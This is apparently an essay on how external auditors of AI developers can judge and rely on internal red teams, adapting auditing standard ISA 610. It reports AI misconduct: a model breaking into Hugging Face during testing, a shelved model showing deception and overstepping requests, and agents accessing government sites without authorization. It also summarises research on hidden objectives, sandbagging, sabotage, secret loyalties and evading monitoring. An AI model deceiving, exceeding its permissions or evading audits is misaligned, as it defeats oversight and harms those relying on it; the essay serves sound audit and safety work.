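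The declaration would also partly fill a gap in professional obligations. An internal auditor who belongs to a professional body may have to answer to it for biased work, but red-teamers generally have no such body. Paragraph A7 accepts internal policies that achieve the same objective, but an employer can change or ignore its own policy when a release is at stake.

### What three developers have disclosed

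Public documents cover reporting lines better than pay. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions on releases. The same person appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends what to do. Leadership can renew members' one-year terms and may make decisions without the group. The group is meant to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

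A committee of OpenAI's board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. However, the framework provides for the committee to get reports and information from leadership, not directly from the testers or the advisory group. In ISA 610's terms, both groups report to management without documented direct access to the board, so an auditor would have to find strong safeguards elsewhere.

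These rules may change. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

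The Financial Times reported in the same month that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems. For an auditor, this reporting line matters more than whether the team still exists. If Jain also manages the people who build the safeguards, as her title suggests, one executive oversees both the tests and the safeguards. The newspaper also linked the change to preparations for a stock market listing, when owning shares could put extra pressure on staff.

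In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone who holds both roles could not count as internal audit, though a review team elsewhere in the company might.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigned internal councils to approve the company's response when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Such councils are part of management. Alphabet's internal audit department would be better placed to be objective, because internal audit departments normally report to the board's audit committee.

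None of these documents explains how the company sets testers' pay, who can dismiss them or whether their bonuses depend on releases. Nor does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California and EU law. An auditor would have to ask the companies for their bonus rules and details of share grants, and should also read employees' exit agreements. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after press reports.

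The companies have published more about staff who raise concerns. Any OpenAI employee can report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework, and the company promises to track such reports and investigate them as appropriate. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provided for anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to board members for complaints about the officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Google DeepMind's framework contained no comparable promises, although Alphabet's general code of conduct prohibits retaliation.

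California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act adds legal protection for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Private external auditors are not on that list, so before interviewing testers, an auditor should get the developer's written promise that the testers may speak freely without retaliation.

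OpenAI's disclosure practice is in dispute. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasoning for major releases, but may redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control. The assessments may still exist, and an auditor could ask to see them. If OpenAI refused, that would be the kind of restriction warned about in paragraph A7.

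OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would grant outside researchers "employee level" access, but the company's pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An external auditor should have its access to logs and staff written into its contract, because it cannot enforce an announcement.

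An auditor could not conclude from public documents alone that testers at any of these three developers are objective enough for the auditor to rely on their work. The testers might still be objective enough, because companies keep most of the evidence in the table private.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that she said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers had voiced the concerns. Beaumont called the decision a delay,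 while Ray wrote that OpenAI would not release the model.

The decision counts in the safety staff's favour. They found a problem, the finding reached people who could stop the release, and the company gave up a planned launch. Its head of safety then explained the reasons under her own name. None of this would be likely at a company whose executives routinely hid bad results.

The decision is weaker evidence that the staff could have stopped the release over the executives' objections. Neither report identifies who made it. Under the 2025 framework, Altman or someone he designated would have decided, and Altman had other reasons to hold back. Beaumont noted that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorization. Altman was also calling for an industry slowdown, and AI executives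 were due to meet President Trump the next day.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this context matters. Suppose an auditor initially sees a 50% chance that the safety staff can hold up a release against the executives' wishes. In a quiet month, the auditor might put the chance that the model would be shelved at 90% if the staff have that power and 10% if they don't. Learning that it was shelved would then raise the auditor's probability that the staff have that power from 50% to 90%. In September 2026, executives might well have shelved the model for their own reasons. If the auditor therefore raises the chance of shelving without staff power from 10% to 60%, the probability that the staff have that power rises only from 50% to 60%.

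The public also sees only some of the decisions. A company may announce that it has held back a model, but it is unlikely to announce that it released one over its testers' objections. Even if a company acted on a bad result from its deception tests, its misuse tests may have been less thorough, including those that produced a good result like the log in the running case.

A series of decisions would be much better evidence. OpenAI should have the records, because it committed in its framework to document relevant reports to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. An auditor could ask for two years of these records, count how often testers or the group wanted more testing or a delay, and see what leadership did. The team could still be objective if leadership rejected a few recommendations and gave good written reasons. If nobody had asked for a delay in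 two years of frequent releases, the auditor should find out why.

### Whether anyone on the payroll can be objective enough

A sceptic could object that these safeguards leave the main problem in place, because the developer still pays the testers. A board committee may set their pay, but its directors answer to shareholders who also gain from releases. Staff who keep objecting may leave or lose influence, until most of the team is comfortable with the company's decisions. Gomez and colleagues, citing Schuett, note that internal audit is hard to keep independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. On this view, an auditor should run every test itself and use the internal log, at most, for ideas about where to attack.

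Accountants would reply that ISA 610 never required internal auditors to be independent. In paragraph 11, the IAASB states that they are not independent of the company in the way an external auditor must be, which is why the standard sets conditions on using their work. The external auditor looks for safeguards of their objectivity, uses less of their work when those safeguards are weaker, repeats some of that work, and remains solely responsible for the conclusion.

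Being paid by the developer should not by itself disqualify an internal team, because the developer normally pays the external auditor too. An outside firm is better protected than an employee because it has other clients and a reputation of its own, but this is a difference of degree. Accountants also treat independence as a matter of degree.

Another weakness of the sceptic's objection is that it applies mainly to favourable results, because employees who gain from a release have little reason to invent successful attacks. If the log showed 30 successes in 1,000 attacks drawn fairly from the defined set, the auditor could reject the developer's 1% claim without worrying much about the team's objectivity. In the running case, however, the log contains only favourable results, so the objection still applies.

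The accountants' reply also has a weakness, because it depends on safeguards that an auditor can observe. When internal auditors count stock in a warehouse, someone else can check their count. But red-teamers decide what to attack and when to stop, and pressure on those decisions may leave no trace. If the most critical testers left a year ago, the team could still have a good reporting line and a sound pay policy. Interviews with former staff would help, but the auditor may not know whom to ask.

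The sceptic's complete ban is therefore too strict, but an auditor would need much better evidence of objectivity than developers have published before relying heavily on a clean red-team log. Even with good evidence, the auditor would have to run attacks itself. Under paragraph A21, internal work alone is unlikely to be enough unless the risk of a material misstatement is low, and an auditor could hardly call that risk low for a new model's safeguards.

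Suppose the auditor in the running case learns that the red team reports to the head of safety, that the red team's leader meets alone with a board committee every quarter, and that no tester worked on the safeguards. The testers all own shares, and the head of safety sets their bonuses without written rules. None of these facts disqualifies the team, but the auditor should use less of the log and run more attacks itself than it would if the board committee set the bonuses.

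## Judging competence and method

A red team that is free to report every failure may still find none because its members do not know how to look for them. The auditor therefore has to evaluate the team's skill and methods as well as its objectivity.

### Competence without a qualification

In paragraph A8 of ISA 610, the IAASB treats competence as a property of "the function as a whole". One brilliant attacker therefore does not make a competent red team, and not every tester has to understand virology if someone who does takes part in the biological tests. The paragraph lists five factors:

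- whether the function's resources suit the size of the organisation and the nature of its operations;
- whether it has policies for hiring and training people and assigning them to work;
- whether its members have technical training and skill in auditing, for which a professional qualification and experience can be evidence;
- whether they know the subject, which in a financial audit means financial reporting and often the company's industry;
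- whether they belong to professional bodies that make them follow standards and keep up their training.

Resources, hiring policies and subject knowledge carry over to red teams easily. Qualifications and professional bodies do not, because AI red-teaming has no settled licence or qualification. Computer security has recognised examinations for people who break into networks with permission, but a candidate can pass one without ever having attacked a language model. Researchers have also complained that nobody has clearly defined an effective AI audit, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

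A job title is a poor guide to competence, because people who do this work vary widely in skill. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make a model fail, both with and without an AI assistant. Their average success rate was 4.0% without the assistant and 14.2% with it, but 35 of them never succeeded in either condition. If people like those 35 had run the 1,000 attacks in the running case, the log might be just as clean even if the safeguards were much weaker.

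An auditor can measure how often the team finds planted defects instead of asking for a certificate. It can also compare the team's past results with failures that outsiders found later, and check whether the team had enough people and computing power for the job.

### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers have planted flaws in language models and counted how often other people or AI agents found them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the system that scored its answers in training, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams that searched for the hidden objective found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model prompts failed. That suggests access matters,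 but with only four teams, a difference in skill could also explain the result.

People cannot replay such a game once they know the answer, so later experiments often used AI agents as the searchers. In July 2025, Anthropic reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that its agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the company pooled the findings of many parallel runs. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agent, so these figures may be too high.

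Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and had been further trained not to admit it. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well than this. On the hardest group of models, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone. An auditor should therefore not treat a red team's deep access as evidence that it can use that access well.

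How a flaw enters a model also affects how easy it is to find. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed in how they were trained. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors limited to prompting almost never detected a planted loyalty unless they already knew whom it favoured.

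Even diligent use of standard methods can miss a flaw. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five small models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers, along with a well-behaved control for each. Ten standard attacks could not tell the flawed models from the controls. Briefly retraining a small share of each model's parameters on examples of the bad behaviour did, because the flawed models learned it faster. But to use this method, an auditor must be able to retrain the model and must already suspect the behaviour. The paper does not establish how often the method misses a flaw or raises a false alarm.

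False alarms matter because a team could find every planted flaw by calling every model flawed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore included harmless models in a test of whether searchers could spot sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during evaluations. The searchers, a team of three or four people, received five models, two of which were sandbagging. Given 160 person-hours to prompt the models and study their internal activity, they classified one correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones, which had odd habits that the opposing team had added to mislead them. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

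AI auditors can also wrongly suspect a model that has no planted flaw. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor rarely cleared such a model if the model's instructions forbade it to deny having a goal. By contrast, an automated check on cheating in *WeightBench* (2026) caught 28 of 29 scripted cheats and raised no alarm on 30 honest controls. An auditor needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to judge a score. *AuditBench* can't be used to measure false alarms because all 56 of its models had a planted behaviour.

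Most of these experiments compared search methods. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, came closer to what an external auditor needs by testing Anthropic's own pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent, run with its usual settings, produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five models correctly. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but left that evidence out when it summarised thousands of them.

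This result supports relying on the combination of agent and researcher, and counts against relying on the agent's summary. But it comes from one test with five models, and Anthropic designed the test and ran it on itself. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so the result provides little evidence about subtler flaws.

### Testing the red team in the running case

The auditor can use the design of these experiments to test the red team in the running case, but not the scores, because that team attacks safeguards and most of the experiments concern hidden behaviour. Someone outside the red team weakens the safeguards in ten test copies of the model, each in a different way, for example by making a filter miss one of the defined attack techniques. The auditor confirms that each weakness is real and mixes the ten copies with ten unaltered ones. The red team then tests all 20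 with its normal tools and hours, without knowing which have been changed.

If the team finds all ten weaknesses, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would find at least 74% of weaknesses like these. (A team with a true detection rate of 74% would find all ten only about 5% of the time, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05.) If the team finds eight, the 74% falls to 49%. Ten weaknesses are therefore enough to identify a poor team but too few to prove that a team is excellent. The auditor can later use the result to estimate the soundness probability, which is the chance that the internal work was good enough to reveal a failure that was there.

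The score applies only to weaknesses like the planted ones. If the auditor bases those on published attacks that the team practises on, the score will overstate the team's ability. Real weaknesses may also be harder to find, or involve techniques that neither side has thought of. And the score measures what the team can do, which may be more than it did in the week before a launch. A low score is easier to interpret, because a team that misses most of the simple weaknesses in a fair test is not competent enough for the auditor to rely on its clean log.

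### Past results and resources

The auditor can also check the team's record, which forecasters call back-testing. For each earlier release, the auditor lists the attacks that outsiders later found, leaving out any that were beyond what the team had been asked to test, and looks for them in the team's log from before the release. Suppose outsiders found 25 working techniques across four releases and the team had already reported 15 of them. The auditor can learn more from the ten misses than from the 60% score. The team may never have tried a technique, may have given up after one attempt, or may have seen it work and scored the answer as a refusal, and each of these failures would need a different remedy.

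To back-test the team's assessments, the auditor needs the developer's private records, including user reports and payments to people who reported flaws, because outsiders do not publish everything they find. The back-test should also include failures inside the company, such as OpenAI's underestimate of the capabilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face. A short list of later failures is only weak evidence in the team's favour if few outsiders tested the model in question.

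Back-testing can also be unfair to a team, because attack tools improve. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested two models and, some months later, a third. Before the second round, the researchers replaced their attacking model because it was no longer the strongest available. They warned that any difference between the rounds could come from the new attacker as well as the new target. Similarly, a technique that works in December may depend on an attacking model that did not exist in June. If the developer has kept the old model and its safeguards, the auditor can repeat the attack with tools that were available to the team at the time.

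The resources a team needs depend on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, data and computing power. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access was decisive when they had to detect whether a developer had replaced a model's real answers with others. These were laboratory simulations, most of them on very small models, so they do not give an auditor a staffing ratio for a red team, but they do show why it would be a mistake to use a single ratio for all safety tests.

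Simple arithmetic can show that a team did too little testing. Four testers working full time for two weeks have about 320 hours. If the developer's defined set contains 40 techniques in each of five languages, they have about an hour and a half for each combination, and their 1,000 attacks amount to five attempts at each. That may be enough to catch a crude weakness, but it is very little compared with the days an attacker can spend on one technique.

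Many red teams now use AI models to generate attacks, and the external auditor has to evaluate those models as part of the team. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that what an automated auditor draws out of a model can depend on the context the automated auditor is given. A red team's score for finding planted weaknesses may therefore be out of date once the team replaces its attacking model or rewrites that model's instructions.

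### A systematic and disciplined approach

A competent team can still work in a way that nobody else can check. Under paragraph A10, internal audit differs from a company's other monitoring in its systematic and disciplined approach. An engineer who attacks a new filter every morning and repairs whatever breaks is doing useful monitoring, and is finished once the filter works. Internal auditors have to produce a conclusion that other people can rely on, and those people need to know what the auditors set out to test, what they left out, and what result would have counted as a failure.

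Paragraph A11 contains two groups of factors. The first is whether the function has, and uses, adequate written procedures for assessing risks and for planning, documenting and reporting its work. The amount of documentation should suit the organisation, so a five-person red team does not need a manual as detailed as a bank's. The second is quality control, such as rules on leadership, staffing and the conduct of each project, and possibly periodic assessments by outsiders. For a red team, quality control would include a second person who rescores a sample of answers and has the authority to send work back.

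An auditor of the running case could ask for these records:

| Record | What it should contain | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attackers the team had in mind, with their skills, time and tools | It describes casual users, but the 1% claim covers determined attackers |
| Test plan | Techniques, number of attempts, method of drawing attacks from the defined set, and rule for stopping | The team wrote it after the first attacks |
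| Model version | The exact model, instructions, filters and settings behind each result | The version on sale has weaker filters |
| Attempt log | Full transcripts of every attempt, including failures, crashed runs and abandoned lines of attack | The team kept only summaries, or the numbering has gaps |
| Grading rules | What counts as a success, who or what scored it, and how often a second scorer agreed | The rules changed after the first borderline answers |
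| Review sign-off | Who reviewed the work, when, and what they changed | One person planned, ran, scored and approved it |
| Deviations | Every departure from the plan, with the reason | The team lists none in a campaign of 1,000 attacks |

Some details of a test are easy to lose. *ACEA* (2026) set an attacking model against several defences, but its run files did not record which models the defences used. The researchers later had to identify four of them by matching the times of the runs to a separate request log. An auditor who finds such a gap in a red team's records may be unable to tell whether the team tested the product that customers now use.

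Auditors need full transcripts because summaries can leave out evidence, as happened in Anthropic's sabotage test. Transcripts also let the auditor repeat some of the attacks. Grading rules can change a score without anyone noticing. In *AuditBench*, for example, the agent could make ten guesses about a model's hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. That is reasonable for comparing tools, but someone who assumed a single guess would overestimate the agent.

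Good records of deviations can be short. *Audit tools of the trade* reports that two transcripts were too long for one of the three scoring models, explains how the two missing scores were treated, and gives the reduced sample size. A red team that records its problems this plainly gives the auditor some reason to trust the rest of its log.

Good records cannot make up for a low score at finding planted weaknesses, because a team can carefully document ineffective attacks. If a highly skilled team has no records, the auditor can still try the team's best attacks but cannot count the team's failure to find problems as evidence of safety.

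### Room for improvisation

Skilled red-teamers may object to a fixed plan because real attackers do not follow one, and because a tester often finds a serious weakness by following up an odd answer. In Anthropic's sabotage test, the researcher found many of the incriminating transcripts by reading those the agent had scored as bizarre. A red team that had to stick to a list of attacks would probably be easier to audit but worse at finding weaknesses.

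The auditor needs the fixed plan because improvised attacks cannot support a claim about the success rate. Testers who improvise choose each attack in light of the last one and stop when they lose interest, so their attempts are not a random sample of the defined set. If a plan drew 600 of the 1,000 attacks at random, only those 600 count towards the 1% claim. They would still be strong evidence, because if the true success rate were 1%, the chance of all 600 failing would be about one in 400. If the plan drew only 200, the chance of all of them failing would be about 13%, which is too high to support the claim with 95% confidence.

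A team can do both exploratory and fixed-plan testing if it keeps them apart. In each exploratory session, it can write down a goal and a time limit, record everything it tries, and note why it abandoned each line of attack. One success within the defined set shows the auditor where to test harder, though it does not refute a claim of "fewer than 1%". When a session turns up a new technique, the team can add it to the next version of the fixed plan and date the change. The people who build the safeguards should not see the plan before testing, or they may prepare for those attacks alone.

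Taylor and colleagues separated planned from exploratory results. They set the rules and time limits before their game began and scored the searchers under them. Afterwards, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging, they tried further methods and reported those results separately. They warned that a method's success at that stage was not strong evidence that the searchers could have won with it. Kane and colleagues preregistered their criteria for choosing which *AuditBench* models to test. An auditor should be wary of a red team that cannot say which of its results were planned and which were exploratory.

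### What a professional standard would add

An external auditor would save time if someone else had already assessed the red team. In *IIA Comments in Response to the Request for Public Comment* (2026), an August 7 letter to the PCAOB, the Institute of Internal Auditors again asked the regulator to have external auditors judge internal audit functions by the institute's standards and external assessments. It also wanted the objectivity criteria in AS 2605 to reflect the chief audit executive's direct reporting line to the board or its audit committee.

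The institute argued that AS 2605 is still largely in its 2003 form, although new professional standards for internal auditors replaced the old ones in January 2025. It also pointed out that AS 2605 has no framework for evaluating internal evidence produced with the help of technology. An auditor would face the same gap when assessing a red team that uses AI models to carry out attacks and score the results. In a letter in May, *IIA Comments in Response to PCAOB Request for Public Comment* (2026), the institute had said that a common benchmark would help PCAOB inspectors decide whether an accounting firm was right to rely on internal work.

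The proposal's main weakness, apart from the institute's own interest in it, is that conforming to general standards does not prove skill in a new subject. The August letter itself cites a survey in which only four in ten internal audit leaders thought their functions were adequately prepared to detect or respond to fraud that uses AI.

An equivalent for red teams would first need a written standard of practice, covering at least the records in the table. It would also need assessors who can attack models themselves, and a practical test with planted weaknesses and clean copies. The weaknesses would have to be new each time, because the models from *AuditBench* and from Taylor and colleagues' game are public and a team could practise on them. One defence, described in *WeightBench*, is to generate test models from a random seed and scramble their internal layout so that memorised answers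 are useless.

The certificate should name the kind of testing it covers, because a team that is good at finding cybersecurity failures may know little biology. Internal auditors are assessed externally every five years, which would be far too long an interval for red teams because attack tools change within months. It would be more realistic to test a team every year, and again whenever it loses key people or changes its main tools. The body that runs the scheme should not sell red-teaming or depend on a few developers for its income.

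Even a good scheme would assess the team in general, and a team that passes could still rush its later work. So the external auditor would still have to examine the plan, log and scoring behind the particular 1,000 attacks it wants to use.

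## Choosing which internal tests to use and which to do directly

Suppose the red team in the running case has passed every check so far. The auditor may now use some of the team's work, but for each kind of test it has to decide whether to accept the team's result or do the test itself.

### The rule in paragraph 18

In paragraph 18 of ISA 610, the IAASB requires the external auditor to use less internal work, and do more of the work directly:

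- the more judgment a test needs, either in planning and running it or in evaluating the results;
- the higher the risk that the claim under test is materially wrong;
- the weaker the support for the internal team's objectivity;
- the lower the team's competence.

The judgment and risk involved vary from test to test, so an auditor may accept one result and set aside another from the same team. If the team's objectivity or competence is weak, the auditor can use less of its work on every test.

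The rule exists to prevent "undue use" of internal work. When the IAASB (2010) published a draft of the revised standard, it acknowledged a perception that external auditors relied too heavily on internal auditors. It had also heard the complaint that its standards did not show external auditors how to make good use of internal auditors' knowledge.

A test needs little judgment if two competent people with the same instructions would almost always get the same answer, as when they count pallets in a warehouse. An auditor can check that count by counting again. Deciding whether a customer who is 90 days late will ever pay takes much more judgment. To check that decision, the auditor has to study the customer and form its own opinion, which is most of the work it hoped to save. Under paragraph A18, internal work alone does not give the auditor enough evidence when a test needs a lot of judgment.

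Risk here means the chance that a particular claim is materially wrong. Riskier claims often take more judgment to test (paragraph A20), and they need more persuasive evidence. Both are reasons for the auditor to do the work directly.

Paragraph A21 adds that unless the risk is low, internal work alone is unlikely to be enough, and the auditor will have to run some tests itself. If the risk is significant, the auditor may use internal work only for procedures that involve limited judgment, however good the internal team is. The Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's updated version, *Auditing Standard ASA 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2023), defines significant risks as those near the upper end of the spectrum of inherent risk, which is the risk of a material error before considering the company's controls. A claim that a model cannot help anyone make a biological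 weapon would almost always fall near that upper end, because a mistake could kill many people.

Paragraph A19 lists the decisions that only the external auditor can make: assessing the risks, judging whether there has been enough testing, evaluating major accounting estimates, judging whether managers are right to assume that the company will stay in business, and evaluating what the accounts disclose. For an auditor of an AI developer, the most important is whether there has been enough testing, because a failed attack is evidence of safety only if the attacker tried hard enough, and someone has to judge how much effort is enough.

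### Safety tests by judgment and risk

Paragraph A16 lists examples of internal work that an external auditor can use, including tests of whether controls operate, observations of stock counts, and the tracing of transactions through a company's information system. Most of this work leaves a record or a physical object that the auditor can examine later. The table below applies the same reasoning to AI safety work. It assumes that the internal team passed the earlier checks comfortably. If the team only just passed, the auditor should use less of its work.

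Elicitation, which appears near the end of the table, is testers' effort to get a model to perform as well as it can before they conclude that it cannot do something.

| Internal work | Judgment | Risk | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a fixed benchmark of everyday questions with an automatic grader | Low | Low | Use the results and repeat a few |
| Rating whether refusals are clear and polite | High | Low | Use the ratings after checking a sample |
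| Checking that each release had the required approvals | Low | Moderate | Use most of it and compare some approvals with the original records |
| Checking that a safeguard was on during a test | Low | High | Use the team's records, but check the configuration directly for the tests behind the main claim |
| Replaying a fixed list of attacks and counting plain refusals | Low | High | Use part of it alongside the auditor's own attacks |
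| Scoring answers that partly comply with a dangerous request | High | High | Score them directly |
| Inventing new attacks | High | High | Follow up the successes and give the failures little weight |
| Choosing the threat model (the attackers to plan for) | High | High | Read the developer's version, then decide independently whether it is adequate |
| Deciding that elicitation was sufficient | High | High | Decide directly |
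| Concluding that a dangerous capability is absent | High | High | Conclude directly, using the auditor's own tests |

Whether an auditor should use an internal test or do the work directly depends on how the developer's team ran the test. Running a fixed benchmark takes little judgment, but choosing the benchmark may take a lot. An automatic grader that compares answers with a key is easy to check. If the grader is a language model, someone wrote its instructions and decided which answers should count as dangerous, so the auditor has to examine those choices before using the scores.

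An auditor can often split a test into a part it can use and a part it must do itself. Paragraph A38 of the IAASB's guidance on direct assistance gives the example of a company at high risk of having overstated how much it will collect from customers. An internal auditor may check how long each invoice has been overdue, which is simple arithmetic on dates, but only the external auditor may judge whether the company has set aside enough for invoices that customers won't pay.

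### The 1,000 attacks, step by step

The auditor can split the red team's campaign in the same way. Because the model is new and a mistake could be serious, the auditor treats the 1% claim as a significant risk and may use only the parts of the campaign that needed limited judgment.

If the team used a program to sample its attacks from the set and saved the random seed, the auditor can rerun the program and check whether it produces the same list. This takes minutes and requires no judgment.

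The developer's red team recorded which filters were on during each attack. The auditor can use these notes after checking them against the developer's deployment records. The notes alone are not enough, because the developer's safety claim depends on these tests.

Sending attacks takes little judgment when a program sends a fixed message and stores the reply, but a lot when a tester talks to the model for an hour and changes tactics after each reply. If the developer ran 700 scripted attacks and 300 of these conversations, for example, the auditor might use the results of the scripted attacks and treat the conversations only as a source of ideas.

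Most replies may be plain refusals that nobody would score differently. But if 50 of the 1,000 replies gave some of the information the attacker wanted, and the team scored them all as failed attacks, the auditor should score those 50 itself. If it decides that five of them (0.5% of the log) were successes, the log no longer supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the success rate is below 1%, even if the attacks were a fair sample. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of five or fewer successes in 1,000 would be about 7%. The chance of four or fewer would be about 3%, so the log would still support the claim with four successes.

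The auditor has to judge whether the red team tried hard enough. Suppose the team tried 1,000 attacks once each, and each try had a 0.1% chance of working. There is about a 37% chance that all of them would fail, so a log with no successes would be unsurprising. But an attacker who could make 50 independent tries would succeed about 5% of the time. Whether the developer's claim is true therefore depends on whether one try or 50 counts as an attack. The developer may have defined this in its claim, but the auditor has to judge whether the definition suits the attackers that the claim's readers are worried about.

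The auditor alone decides whether all the evidence, including its own attacks, supports the claim. Under paragraph A22, the auditor's work can lead it to reassess the risk partway through the audit, which can affect how much internal work it uses. If the auditor's tenth attack gets through safeguards that the red team never got past, the auditor should probably stop using the red team's log until it finds out why.

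The auditor can therefore use much of the log, but mainly the parts that were easy to produce. A developer can replay a list of attacks overnight, and so can an auditor with access. The harder work takes weeks, as experts think of new attacks, argue about borderline answers and decide whether a determined person could do better. The most important safety work is usually in the last four rows of the table, where paragraph 18 leaves the least room for reliance. A good red team is therefore unlikely to make an audit much cheaper, at least for claims about severe harm.

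### When the auditor cannot do the important tests itself

A developer could object that the rule assigns the hardest tests to outside auditors, who are the least able to do them. The red team has had more time and better access than an outside auditor, and may be much better at elicitation. The IAASB wrote paragraph 18 for a profession in which external auditors usually know at least as much about auditing accounts as internal auditors do. If the auditor of an AI developer is less skilled than the red team, the auditor's own test may find less than the red team's would have.

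This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show that the red team's conclusion can replace the auditor's. The auditor can still start from the red team's best attacks. If the auditor lacks skill, it can hire specialists who answer to it and not to the developer. A lack of access or time is harder to fix, because the developer usually controls the access and often the timetable.

If the auditor still cannot do the tests, it has to give a weaker opinion or decline to give one on the claim. It could narrow the claim, for example to scripted attacks with a single attempt each. It could also report only that it found no successful attack in three weeks of prompting, which leaves open what a better search would find. It should not use the red team's judgment in place of its own to state the strong conclusion, because readers would assume that an independent firm had decided the hard questions.

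Under ISA 705, another of the IAASB's standards, a financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence gives a qualified opinion, which names the gap. If the gap is so large that it could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor instead issues a disclaimer, which means giving no opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites ISA 705 in support of a tougher rule. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the paper proposes that the auditor draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company's claim. It also calls for a fair process for settling disputes. The rule is tougher because a disclaimer leaves open whether the claim is true. It seems reasonable for an unexplained refusal, because a company with a good result would normally want the auditor to confirm it. It would be unfair if the evidence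 was missing because the auditor had agreed to a short audit and ran out of time.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need a quick way to see how strong an auditor's opinion is. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each described by the auditor's access, its methods and the errors it could miss. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's unverified claims.

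| Level | Use of company statements | Main methods | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Relies heavily on them and mostly takes them at face value | A few weeks to a few months of private tests and limited red-teaming, document review, interviews with key staff | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
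| AAL-2, moderate | Uses them to plan the work, but bases conclusions mainly on direct evidence | Months of extensive red-teaming, repeats of a sample of internal tests, interviews across departments, some continuous monitoring | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Verifies every important part of the safety argument directly | Several years of continuous monitoring, full access to models, authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
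| AAL-4, very high | Assumes that the company may be trying to cheat | Checks built into the hardware, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets during audits. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, again with heavy investment.

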